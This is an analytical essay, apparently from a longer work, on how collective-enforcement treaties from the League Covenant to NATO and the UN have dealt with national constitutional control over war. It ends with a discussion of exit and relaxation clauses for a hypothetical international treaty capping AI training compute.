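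Lodge wrote that he would have strongly favoured a simple promise to help France against an unprovoked German attack, and that if Americans went to France's aid again they would go "without asking anybody's leave". But he would not tolerate a promise that was subject to the League's authority.

In November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty with Lodge's reservations by 39 votes to 55 and the treaty without them by 38 to 53, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. In March 1920 it adopted a broader reservation on Article 10, by 54 votes to 26 (Voteview, *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 261*), which also ruled out any duty to protect other countries through economic discrimination. On 19 March the treaty with reservations won a majority, 49 to 35 (The New York Times, *Senate Defeats Versailles Peace Treaty with a Vote of 49 to 35*, 1920), but fell seven votes short of the two thirds it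 needed.

Forty-nine senators were ready to join the League if Congress kept the decision on war, so the constitutional objection alone did not keep the United States out. The treaty failed because some senators opposed the League on any terms and Wilson urged his supporters to reject Lodge's reservations. If Article 10 was only a moral obligation, as Wilson said, the reservation to it changed little in law. But he believed it cut the heart out of the Covenant, and he had a point, since a moral promise that the Senate had publicly disclaimed would hardly have deterred an aggressor.

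### Canada's amendment

Canada joined the League but disliked Article 10 just as much. It asked for the article's repeal at the first Assembly in 1920, and in 1922 it proposed adding that no member had to engage in an act of war "without the consent of its Parliament, legislature or other representative body". The League of Nations' *Amendment to Article 10 of the Covenant* (1923) prints the replies of twenty governments, of which the most useful are those of France and Poland, which disagreed.

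France thought Canada's amendment unnecessary because, in its view, states could already carry out Article 10 only under their own constitutional rules. A parliament that had voted for the Covenant, France argued, had not given its government "a permanent mandate" to take measures that would normally need a vote. Under this reading, a country under attack would have to wait while dozens of parliaments debated whether to help it. Poland held that every parliament had approved enforcement in advance by ratifying the Covenant, so requiring fresh consent would amount to abolishing the article. That would allow a vote in 1919 to send a country to war in 1939, after several elections.

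Greece said the waiting mattered because Article 10 was valuable mainly for preventing attacks, and this effect would disappear if nobody knew in advance which members would take part. Suppose a small state needs the help of four others, and each of their parliaments has an independent 80 per cent chance of voting for war. All four will help only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), and an aggressor can calculate this too.

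Other governments disagreed about whether a treaty should mention parliaments. The Netherlands and Belgium considered the relation between a government and its parliament a domestic matter. Hungary supported Canada because its own constitution required parliament's approval before the army could go abroad. Sweden saw no need for the change because, in its view, no member had to follow a military recommendation from the Council, whatever that member's constitution required.

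Canada then settled for a resolution interpreting the article. The Greymouth Evening Star's *League of Nations* (1923) summarised its terms: the Council would have to take account of each state's geographical situation and special conditions, and each member would consider under its own constitutional powers how far it was bound to use its forces. When the Assembly voted in September 1923, many states abstained and only Persia voted against, but the resolution failed because it needed unanimity. Lomer Gouin, the Canadian delegate, claimed that Canada had in effect won, and he was probably right, since all the principal powers had voted in favour. The Greek delegate said that if the great powers took such a narrow view of the Covenant, the small ones should know at once.

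The resolution left open who would decide whether aggression had occurred. Some delegates wanted each state to decide for itself, while others insisted that the Council's finding had to be final.

In the same month, another committee of the same Assembly was strengthening the Council's powers in the draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance. Governments came within one vote of declaring that the use of troops was for national authorities to decide, yet they also sent out a treaty that provided for nearly the opposite. Canada's 1924 reply to that treaty was predictable from the debate on Article 10.

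In the League's largest test, each government decided for itself whether to act, as Canada had wanted. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the other Council members found that it had broken the Covenant. About fifty governments then agreed to impose sanctions. None sent troops, and they lifted the sanctions in July 1936 while Italy still occupied Ethiopia.

### The UN Charter's promise of forces

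The drafters of the Charter wanted to correct this. They gave the fifteen-member Security Council, which had eleven members until 1965, powers that work in sequence:

1. Under Article 39 the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.
2. It may then order measures short of force, such as an embargo, under Article 41, or take military action under Article 42.
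3. Members agree in Article 25 to carry out its decisions, and under Article 48 it determines whether all of them or only some must act.
4. The troops come from Article 43, in which members undertake to make forces available "on its call", but in accordance with special agreements that each state ratifies under its own constitution.

Articles 39 and 48 resemble the powers that alarmed Norway in 1924, and the Council does not need unanimity, although each of the five permanent members has a veto. Article 43 restores some of the control that states lose under the other two articles, because a state that has ratified no agreement has not promised any particular soldiers. The Charter also treated states outside the Council better than the 1923 draft had. Harvard Law School's *Arts 43–47 Primer* (2024) explains that, under Article 44, such a state could vote on Council decisions about using troops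 it supplied.

The Senate approved the UN Charter by 89 votes to 2. Congress then defined its own role by passing the United Nations Participation Act of December 1945. The Act's sixth section, still in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, lets the president negotiate an agreement with the Security Council on the numbers, types, readiness and general location of American forces, but Congress must approve it. After that, the president needs no further authorisation to supply those forces when the Council calls for them. The section does not authorise him to supply any others.

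This resembles Poland's 1923 position, with an upper limit added. Congress would vote once, on the size of the force, and the president and the Council would choose the wars. Senator Burton Wheeler proposed an amendment requiring Congress to vote each time, much as Lodge had wanted, but the Senate defeated it 65 to 9. Congress had once insisted on deciding every case, but was now prepared to give that up within a limit it set itself.

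Congress has never had an Article 43 agreement to approve. No state has ever concluded one, because the great powers could not agree on the forces. Their chiefs of staff, sitting as the Military Staff Committee, reported general principles to the Security Council on 30 April 1947. The United Nations' *Article 43* reproduces those principles as the Council amended them. The Soviet Union wanted the five permanent members to contribute equal forces. The others wanted each member to contribute what it had most of, which would have left the United States supplying most of the ships and aircraft. They also disagreed about where to base the forces.

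The Council does order sanctions, and states mostly obey without a new vote at home. On 17 May 1994 it imposed an arms embargo on Rwanda. Nine days later President Clinton issued an executive order banning arms sales to Rwanda from American territory, even where a seller already had a contract or a licence. He relied partly on section 5 of the Participation Act, in which Congress had authorised such measures in advance. Congress can still overrule the Council at home if it accepts that the country will break its treaty obligations. In 1971 it allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome despite UN sanctions, and a federal appeals court ruled the next year that it had the power to do so. Joint enforcement has therefore moved real decisions about embargoes to an international body, but not decisions about sending soldiers.

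### Korea

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The Security Council determined that day that the invasion was a breach of the peace, but it had no forces to send, so it could not act as the drafters of Article 42 had planned. On 27 June it instead recommended that members give South Korea the help it needed to repel the attack. The Soviet delegate could have vetoed this but was boycotting the Council over China's seat. In July the Council recommended that states sending troops place them under a unified command and asked the United States to appoint the commander.

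Sixteen of the UN's roughly sixty members sent combat troops to Korea, and each decided how many to send. If the only concern is whether outsiders can order a country to fight, the Korean War gave Norway and Canada no reason to worry.

President Truman never asked Congress to authorise the Korean War, in which more than 36,000 Americans died. He ordered American aircraft and ships into action before the UN Security Council recommended military help, and at a press conference he accepted a reporter's description of the war as a police action under the United Nations. In a memorandum of 3 July 1950, the State Department argued that the president could send forces on his own authority, and it counted the UN's survival as an effective organisation among the American interests he was protecting. Tom Connally, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had reportedly advised Truman not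 to ask for a vote because he already had the right to act as commander-in-chief and under the UN Charter.

*The Korean War: On What Legal Basis Did Truman Act?* (Fisher 1995) concludes that the UN gave Truman no legal basis for going to war without Congress. Under the UN Participation Act, a president could supply combat troops to the Security Council without a fresh vote only under an agreement that Congress had approved, and no such agreement existed. Truman had assured the Senate in July 1945 that he would bring any such agreement to Congress.

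Fisher's reading of the Act is hard to fault, since section 6 explicitly limits its authorisation to the agreed forces. But Truman's defenders can rely on the constitution instead, in which case the Council's vote gave him a political argument more than a legal power. It is also difficult to blame the UN entirely, because Truman acted before the Council recommended military action and might well have acted even if it never had.

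### NATO and the European army

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 left each ally to decide whether to go to war. Under Article 5, an attack on one counts as an attack on all, but each ally has to take only "such action as it deems necessary". The Brennan Center's *NATO’s Article 5 Collective Defense Obligations, Explained* notes that an ally may therefore send equipment or impose sanctions instead of fighting. Article 5 does not authorise an American president to send troops, and Article 11 adds that members carry out the treaty in accordance with their own constitutional processes. Senators were nervous about automatic commitments even before the allies signed, and CEPA's *Willfully Vague* traces one such worry to Senator Forrest Donnell in 1948.

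A promise this loose would not have satisfied Romania or Estonia in 1924. NATO made it convincing by putting soldiers where the attack would come. In 1951 Truman decided, without asking Congress, to send four more divisions to Europe. The Senate approved them but said in a nonbinding resolution that he should send no more without Congress's consent. Congress kept its legal right to decide whether to go to war, but if the Soviet army had attacked, those divisions would have been fighting before Congress could meet.

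Six European states meanwhile tried something much closer to the 1923 draft. In May 1952, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, which would have merged most of their forces into one army. Members could have kept national forces only for certain purposes, such as defending overseas territories. A joint Commissariat would have run the army and issued permits for making war materials. If anyone attacked a member, the others and the common army would have had to give "all military and other aid and assistance in their power", whereas each NATO member may choose how to respond.

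France had proposed the plan in 1950 to rearm West Germany without creating a German army. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly rejected it on a procedural motion, by 319 votes to 264. Communists opposed German rearmament in any form, Gaullists objected to losing the French army, and the socialists split. Édouard Herriot, who had helped launch the Geneva Protocol thirty years earlier, told the deputies that the treaty would be the end of France.

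The vote may be a less clear victory for constitutional control than it looks. Within two months, France signed a revised Brussels Treaty with Britain and the other five countries, which also promised an attacked member all the military and other aid in the others' power. French deputies narrowly approved it that December. They therefore accepted a strict duty to help, and even a West German army inside NATO, but they had refused to hand over the army that would perform the duty. The comparison is imperfect because British membership also made the second treaty more attractive to France, but it fits Lodge's view of the French guarantee in 1919 fairly well.

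### The Gulf

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. On 29 November the Security Council authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" unless Iraq complied with the Council's demands by 15 January 1991. The resolution named no participants, set no troop numbers and appointed no commander, and no state had to take part. Germany and Japan paid billions of dollars towards the war but sent no combat troops.

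President George H. W. Bush went to the Council before Congress. By December he had several hundred thousand troops in the region, and Dick Cheney, his defence secretary, told senators that the president needed no further authorisation. Bush still asked Congress for a vote in January. The House approved the war by 250 to 183 and the Senate by 52 to 47, so three senators changing sides would have defeated the resolution. When he signed it, Bush wrote that he had not changed his view of his constitutional powers.

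Congress had a real vote and might have refused to authorize the war. But it voted three days before a deadline that the Council had set at American urging, when a refusal would have embarrassed the United States before the coalition it had assembled. The mandate made it harder for Congress to refuse, though Congress kept the right to do so.

Lawyers debated at the time whether Bush needed Congress's approval. Thomas Franck and Faiza Patel (1991) argued in *UN Police Action in Lieu of War* that the Charter had replaced the old kind of war with collective policing, and that the United States had consented to this system when it joined the UN. In their view, Congress's power to declare war did not apply to such policing in the old way. Michael Glennon (1991) disagreed in *The Constitution and Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter*. He argued that the Council's resolution only permitted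 states to use force, so the United States had no international duty to fight that could displace Congress's role.

Glennon's argument is the stronger one in the case of the Gulf. Permission from the Council leaves the choice to the state, and the state's constitution determines who makes it. Franck and Patel's reasoning would be much stronger if the Council had ordered the United States to send troops under an Article 43 agreement, but Congress would already have voted on that agreement.

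### Germany's parliamentary army

Germany stayed out of the fighting in the Gulf largely because many Germans believed their constitution, the Basic Law, forbade military operations outside NATO territory. In the following years, the government sent ships to monitor the embargo against Yugoslavia, crews for NATO surveillance aircraft over Bosnia, and soldiers to Somalia. The opposition Social Democrats sued over these missions, as did the Free Democrats, who were part of the government.

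In July 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany could take part in military operations of the collective security systems it had joined, including the UN and NATO. But the government needed approval from the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before sending armed forces into such an operation. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must then seek approval at once and recall the troops if the Bundestag refuses. The Bundestag can't order a mission itself. The court thus took the position France had taken in 1923, that joining the system was not permission for every later operation.

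In its June 2009 ruling on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, the same court protected this rule against further integration. It read the treaty as giving the EU no power to use German soldiers without the Bundestag's approval. If other member states tried to create that power through a Council decision, the German representative would have to vote against it. Few courts have answered the constitutional objection so explicitly.

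A government can put pressure on parliament to consent. In November 2001, after NATO had invoked Article 5 for the only time in its history, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder asked the Bundestag to approve up to 3,900 troops for the American-led campaign against terrorism. He tied the request to a vote of confidence in his government and won by 336 to 326. Several members who disliked the mission voted for it to save the coalition.

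Parliamentary control in Germany also affects its allies. NATO's surveillance aircraft fly with mixed crews, so when Germany stayed out of the Libyan war in 2011, it withdrew its crew members and others had to replace them. As armies merge more closely, one parliament's refusal becomes more disruptive, and its allies will press it harder to approve.

### Do mandates replace parliaments?

National control may have survived because states refused to delegate it. No council has ever ordered an unwilling state to send troops into battle. The failures of the Geneva Protocol and the European army fit this explanation. Article 43 fits less well, since Congress had agreed to delegate within limits, and a quarrel between the great powers then prevented the delegation.

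The other reading is that legislatures lost control anyway, to their own governments, which cite international mandates instead of asking for a vote. Korea is the main example, and Haiti is another. In July 1994 the Security Council authorised force to remove Haiti's military rulers, and that September Clinton sent troops without a vote in Congress. In October, with the troops already there, Congress passed a law stating that he "should have sought and welcomed Congressional approval" first (Justia). The law also gave the president seven days to explain the mission's objectives (U.S. Code 1994).

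Libya is the clearest case. In 2011 the Security Council passed a resolution that permitted force there but did not require it. The Obama administration's lawyers argued that the bombing did not need congressional approval, partly because the United States had a national interest in supporting the Council's credibility, and they cited the Korean memorandum of 1950. The House later refused, by 295 votes to 123, to authorise the operation, but the bombing continued.

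After Vietnam, Congress tried to stop presidents from taking the country to war alone. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 calls for the "collective judgment" of Congress and the president when American forces enter hostilities. It also bars anyone from inferring authority to fight from a treaty unless Congress has passed legislation specifically granting that authority. Presidents have mostly treated such limits as open to interpretation.

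But blaming mandates requires showing that presidents behave differently without them. The larger American operations since 1945, and some of the better-known smaller ones, suggest that presidents do not.

| Operation | Security Council mandate | Authorisation by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | Yes, as a recommendation | No |
| Vietnam, from 1964 | No | Yes |
| Grenada, 1983 | No | No |
| Panama, 1989 | No | No |
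| Gulf, 1991 | Yes | Yes |
| Haiti, 1994 | Yes | No |
| Kosovo, 1999 | No | No (the Senate approved, the House tied) |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | No, but the Council affirmed the right of self-defence | Yes |
| Iraq, 2003 | Disputed | Yes |
| Libya, 2011 | Yes | No |

Congress authorised one of the four operations with a clear mandate and three of the other six. The difference is in the direction critics expect, but there are only ten cases, and the size of the war explains them better. Congress voted to authorise every large war on the list except Korea, and none of the small ones. Korea should therefore worry defenders of constitutional control most, because the president fought a large war without a vote in Congress, and both he and the senator who advised him appealed to the UN.

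Evidence from other democracies is more favourable to parliaments. In *The Interface of National Constitutional Systems with International Law and Institutions on Using Military Forces* (2003), Lori Damrosch saw a general trend towards greater parliamentary control over sending troops into hostilities. In Britain, for example, the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 in August 2013 against a government motion on military action in Syria, and the government gave up its plan to take part. But no law required that vote, and in 2018 a later government bombed Syrian targets without holding one.

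Hungary supported Canada's amendment in 1923, but eighty years later, as a new member of NATO, it amended its constitution so that the government alone could approve deployments based on a NATO decision. Parliament gave up its vote so that the country could respond to the alliance more quickly. The NATO treaty did not require this change, since Article 11 leaves each ally's procedure to its own constitution. Germany has kept its parliamentary vote under the same article.

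## Consent by ratification, by veto and by exit

Defenders of joint enforcement argue that a state has agreed to every treaty duty, much as Hungary's parliament chose to give up its vote on NATO deployments. A government can consent by ratifying the treaty. If it holds a veto, it can also consent to each decision of the joint body, and if it is free to leave, it consents in a looser sense by staying. How well consent answers the constitutional objection depends on which of these forms a state has, and many states have only the first.

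### A ship at the Kiel Canal

On 21 March 1921 a British steamer, the Wimbledon, arrived at the Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany was neutral in the war between Poland and Russia and had banned the transit of arms to either side, so the canal's traffic director turned the ship away. It waited eleven days and then sailed through the Danish straits instead, which took two more days. Britain, France, Italy and Japan took the matter to court, as Germany had suggested.

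The applicant states argued that Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles opened the Kiel Canal to the ships of all nations at peace with Germany, including Britain. Germany replied that a neutral's rights in wartime were an essential part of its sovereignty, and that it neither could nor intended to give them up in advance. In August 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice rejected this argument in *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). The judges declined to see "an abandonment of its sovereignty" in a state's promise to do or not to do a particular act. They accepted that such a promise restricts how the state may use its sovereign rights, but held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". They would read a limit on sovereignty narrowly if its wording was unclear, but they found Article 380 clear.

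The judgment came a month before the League Assembly's committee strengthened the draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance. It disposes of the crudest constitutional objection, that a sovereign state cannot bind itself at all, but it is a much weaker answer to Norway's complaint. Germany's promise was definite and set out in a text anyone could read in 1919, whereas a party to the draft treaty would have promised to help in whatever form the Council later determined. The court was talking about "a particular act", and that phrase is hard to apply to an order to send two divisions to a war that was unforeseen when the promise was made.

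Germany's consent was also peculiar, since it had signed the Treaty of Versailles under an Allied ultimatum. Hathaway notes that modern law voids a treaty if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat of force. An American fleet could not lawfully force Japan to open its ports today, as Commodore Perry's ships did in the 1850s. The law still allows milder pressure. Hathaway cites the political scientist Lloyd Gruber, who thinks Mexico would have preferred no North American trade deal at all. In his account, Mexico ratified the North American Free Trade Agreement because the United States and Canada already had a deal and staying outside it would have left Mexico worse off.

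### What a legislature agrees to when it ratifies

Hathaway's defence of delegation relies on revocation even more than on ratification. An international body controls a state only as long as the state lets it, so she regards most delegation as another way for domestic authorities to use their power. But she sees difficulties that consent does not remove, and two matter a great deal for enforcement treaties: governments change, and international bodies do things their founders did not expect.

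A treaty binds a state's later governments, however different they are from the one that signed it. Hathaway counted 261 entirely new constitutions since 1960 among the 187 states that had some form of constitutional government when she wrote. A democracy may inherit a dictator's promises, and if the dictator also delegated power to an international body, the democracy inherits whatever rules that body later makes. Yet a treaty would be nearly useless if it lapsed with each change of government. Two countries that have settled a border can stop garrisoning it and build roads there because the next government on the other side can't freely reopen the question.

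Her main example of an unexpected result is the European Court of Justice, which ruled that European Community law overrides national law and that individuals can rely on it in national courts. Neither principle was in the founding treaty, and Hathaway cites research showing that member governments opposed the change. She also replies on the court's behalf that governments that set up such a body know the law will develop, and may want some decisions taken out of their own hands. This is a convincing argument that they accepted some development, but it does little to show that they agreed to any particular change.

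Some treaties let an international body change states' obligations without new ratification. A state can often escape the change by objecting, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets a two-thirds majority tighten some limits for all parties, including those that voted against. Hathaway reports an argument by Curtis Bradley, who co-wrote the article on the concept of delegation, that when the executive alone handles such changes, the arrangement arguably gives it power that the American constitution does not. The legislature has approved the original limit but has no vote on the stricter one. An AI treaty with an adjustable compute cap would raise the same problem.

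### How common is real delegation?

Guzman and Landsidle (2008), in *The Myth of International Delegation*, argue that the delegation critics worry about hardly exists. They found only two large cases in which states had handed important decisions to an international body, the European Union and the UN Security Council. Most of the other cases they examined involved less delegation than they first appeared to. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had never adjusted a limit without consensus, and a vote could affect only chemicals that a state had already agreed to phase out. The World Trade Organization has voting rules, but its members decide by consensus. If a majority tried to vote an organisation new powers, the outvoted states could leave, so the vote would in effect reopen the negotiation.

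Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, used a sample from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that almost half of international agreements delegate something, most often the settlement of disputes. But Guzman and Landsidle report from the same research that, of nearly a hundred agreements, none lets a third party make rules beyond those in the text. Seven let the member states do so together, and some of those may require unanimity.

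Both sets of numbers can be right, because "delegation" covers so much. Guzman and Landsidle remark that on the broadest definition, countries that attend the Olympics have delegated the awarding of medals. Bradley and Kelley, who proposed that definition, also stress that the extent of a delegation depends on its legal effect and on how independent the body is. For a council that can order troops abroad or lower a limit on computing power, a figure of none in a hundred, or seven at most, is therefore much more accurate than "almost half".

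The rarity of strong delegation is little comfort, though, to a government asked to join one of the exceptions. Guzman and Landsidle themselves find arms control and environmental agreements more prone to delegation than other kinds. They accept, for instance, that the IAEA's 1997 model protocol delegates more than trivial authority. It lets a majority of the agency's board change the lists of activities and equipment that states must declare, although a national security exception limits the effect. The counts would also look the same if states had considered strong delegation and refused it as too burdensome, which is roughly what happened to the 1923 draft. Koremenos found that delegation to outsiders is more common when an agreement is hard to enforce, when the future is uncertain, and when the parties are numerous and diverse. A disarmament treaty usually has all of these features.

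### Baruch's attempt to suspend the veto

A state with a veto consents separately to each decision. Guzman and Landsidle explain that under unanimity, a change can pass only if it leaves no member worse off. If sanctions would benefit each of nine states by 5 units and harm the tenth by 1 unit, the tenth can block them unless the others compensate it. A state accused of cheating nearly always stands to lose from enforcement, and its allies may too.

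The United States tried to deal with this in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed as US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority. It would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Violators would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself or anyone else. Baruch wanted to suspend the veto only for this purpose.

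Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and only then work out controls. He refused any change to the veto. The Soviet Union had few allies in the UN in 1946, so states that mostly sided with Washington would have decided any majority vote on violations. The Soviet Union would also have had to open its mines and laboratories during a transition while the Americans kept their bombs. Gromyko later attacked the inspection powers as interference in the internal affairs of states.

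On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went to the Security Council, where the veto still applied, and in 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution to approve it. Abolishing a veto requires the consent of the states that hold it, and those most likely to use it have the least reason to agree.

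Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee whose report Baruch reworked, thought the punishment clause was useless as well as provocative. He thought that if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were, and that what they needed was early warning. This seems right about great powers, but it is less persuasive about a small violator with a powerful ally, because without the clause the ally could veto punishment in the Security Council.

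### Finland's two suggestions

Finland had made a milder proposal in January 1924, in its reply to the League of Nations on the draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance. It accepted that the Council could hardly drop unanimity for this treaty while the Covenant still required it for nearly everything else, but it asked for two changes.

The first concerned the decision, due within four days, on who was the victim of aggression. Finland wanted the Council to decide this by majority, because it saw the decision as only a statement of fact and thought that letting one member block it might amount to "a denial of justice". The second concerned the measures to be taken. If the Council could not agree on them unanimously, each party would be free, but not obliged, to take any measures that two thirds of the Council recommended. Finland took this rule from the convention that had neutralised the Åland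 Islands, a Finnish archipelago in the Baltic.

The two-thirds proposal would permit governments to act against an aggressor without requiring them to. One friend of the aggressor could no longer block the others, and outvoted governments would not have to send troops. The Security Council's 1990 resolution on Kuwait worked in a similar way. The weakness for a country like Finland, which is small and has a large neighbour, is that all its neighbours might receive permission to help and choose not to.

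Majority voting on the aggressor would have had a greater effect than Finland's description suggests. Naming an aggressor can require a political judgement, as in Chicherin's example of Port Arthur, and the duty to help the victim followed from that judgement. A bare majority could therefore have obliged Norway to help the victim, although the Council would still have had to agree unanimously on what the help should be.

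### How much unanimity costs

Simple arithmetic shows why Finland cared. Suppose that a violation has occurred and that each member of a council votes to act with probability p, independently of the others. All n members agree with probability pⁿ. The League Council had ten seats in 1924, so a two-thirds majority would have required at least seven votes. The chance of exactly k votes out of ten is C(10,k) × pᵏ × (1−p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10,k) is the number of ways to choose k members from ten. Adding this up for k from 7 to 10 gives the chance that at least seven members agree.

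| Voting rule | Each member agrees with probability 0.95 | Each member agrees with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All of ten members | 60% | 11% |
| Both of two members | 90% | 64% |
| At least seven of ten | 99.9% | 88% |

If ten members each have a 0.95 probability of agreeing, independently of one another, they will fail to reach unanimity about 40 per cent of the time. A veto blocks action much less often in a small body, which is one attraction of the two-member council in a recent AI treaty draft. Finland also noted that the 1923 Council might need three unanimous votes, to find that a threat existed, to name the aggressor and to choose the measures. At the same probability, all three votes would succeed only 21 per cent of the time (0.95³⁰).

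A voting rule should also protect states that have done nothing wrong. Suppose each member has a 30 per cent chance of being misled into voting against an innocent state. A council of ten that must be unanimous would almost never condemn that state, and one that needs seven votes would do so about 1 per cent of the time. A council of two that must be unanimous would do so 9 per cent of the time. Under these assumptions the two-thirds rule is better than the council of two at both tasks, though it takes away everyone's veto.

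Real governments do not vote independently. They see much of the same evidence and talk to one another beforehand, which makes unanimity more likely than the table suggests. If all ten always voted alike, they would all vote yes 95 per cent of the time, as often as one member alone. Alliances make unanimity less likely. If one member will protect the accused whatever the evidence shows, unanimity is impossible, but at least seven of the other nine would still vote yes 99 per cent of the time if each had an independent 95 per cent chance of doing so. Members can also win over a reluctant colleague by weakening the sanctions, so a council may agree unanimously on measures that hardly affect the violator.

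None of this helps a state that has no veto, such as Norway under the 1923 draft. In the UN Security Council, 188 of the UN's 193 members have no veto. Guzman and Landsidle, who dismiss most talk of delegation, call the Council a consequential delegation for all 188. If an AI treaty had a two-member council, every other party would be in the same position. These states consent when they ratify, and after that their main protection is the right to leave. Even that right is doubtful in the UN, because the Charter has no withdrawal clause and, as Hathaway notes, most lawyers regard it as irrevocable.

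### Supreme interests

Arms control treaties are usually easier to leave. Since the 1960s many have contained a standard clause that lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of its country, provided it gives notice and says what the events are. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit terms of several such treaties. The notice period is six months under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, three under the Biological Weapons Convention, and twelve under the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. The 2017 treaty also keeps a withdrawing state bound while it is in an armed conflict. Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty as well, but that treaty's Article X requires three.

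A state that wants to leave judges for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger. Guzman and Landsidle quote a study of the equivalent clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which found that other parties would in practice accept almost any statement as valid notice. So the clause mainly requires a government to explain itself publicly and then wait.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in this way in 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered the country's ability to defend itself against missiles from terrorists or rogue states. He did not ask Congress. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, arguing that a president could not end a treaty alone, and a federal judge dismissed the case. The exit clause kept the United States free to decide, but it did not ensure that Congress took part. Anyone who offers withdrawal as an answer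 to the constitutional objection therefore has to say who within the country may exercise that right.

North Korea is the only party that has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, and suspended the withdrawal in June with one day left in the notice period. On 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that only one day of its original notice remained. It cited American hostility and an IAEA resolution. Many parties have never recognised the withdrawal, and the United States still treats North Korea as a violator of the treaty. After North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it retract its withdrawal.

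The clause thus gave North Korea a legal argument but very little protection from what followed. It also did little for the other parties, because North Korea had built up its plutonium programme while still a member, and even a full three months' notice would have been too short for its neighbours to do much about it.

### How limits on AI might end

A state can also recover its freedom if the limits expire or loosen. Most AI treaty proposals assume this will happen eventually but give little detail about when. Finke discusses the timing in a paper from a July 2026 workshop in Seoul. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the compute used to train a model, with some less capable countries outside the agreement. He also assumes that no party can switch off another's chips, so the parties comply mostly to protect their reputations.

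Finke lists seven possible conditions for raising the cap and grades each on four criteria. Accuracy means the condition tracks whether the risks of AI have fallen, even when companies or governments try to game it. Verifiability means everyone can tell when the condition is met. Preservation of sovereignty depends mostly on whether a state keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind about AI, and precedent on whether earlier treaties have used the condition successfully. He ranks accuracy as most important, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

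| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Preservation of sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
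| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke assigned the grades by judgement, without a scoring formula, and they are fairly rough. For example, he rates the precedent for a treaty with no relaxation condition as low in his text but medium in his table. The reasoning behind his sovereignty grades is more useful than the grades themselves. A treaty with no provision for its own end scores low because, under the general law of treaties, it normally lasts until all the parties agree to end it. A global AI project also scores low because it could become powerful compared with any one member, and because a country whose participation was required could keep the limits in force by staying out.

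Individual withdrawal scores high on sovereignty and low on accuracy, largely because each state judges its own case. A government's departure shows only that it wants to leave, not whether AI has become safe. Finke thinks "preparedness", which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, would track the risk best. But somebody has to judge the progress, and if a council of experts does so, governments may be bound by a risk assessment they do not share.

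Finke recommends limits that would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. The parties themselves would have to accept these conditions, and if they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre to date was completed in that time, so members should have time to stay ahead if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements by Koremenos and Allison Nau, about a quarter had notice periods that short.

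Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, compared with the disputes over withdrawal from later treaties. But after a fixed term, any party could end the 1922 treaty for everybody on two years' notice, without giving a reason, and Japan gave that notice in December 1934. The treaty's record is therefore better evidence for a fixed term and a long notice period than for having no exit.

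An expiry date also changes what a veto can do. A single party can keep the limits in force if the treaty has no end date and only unanimous consent can end it, but can end the limits if the treaty expires unless all parties renew it. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the parties might decide instead, which would reduce the danger of one holdout but leave the other parties without a veto. He also expects companies that foresee the end of the limits to prepare in the meantime to build faster, and to lobby their governments as the date approaches.

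### Why easy exit is worth less to everyone else

In 1924 Finland objected that the draft treaty would be difficult to bring into effect and easy to denounce. Article 19 did not make clear whether a party could leave during the first fifteen years, and the departure of one great power might cause the whole treaty to collapse. If so, Finland concluded, the treaty would offer very slender security. If each of the four permanent members independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaving each year, the chance that all four would remain after fifteen years would be about 55 per cent (0.99⁶⁰). With a 5 per cent annual chance of leaving, it would be under 5 per cent.

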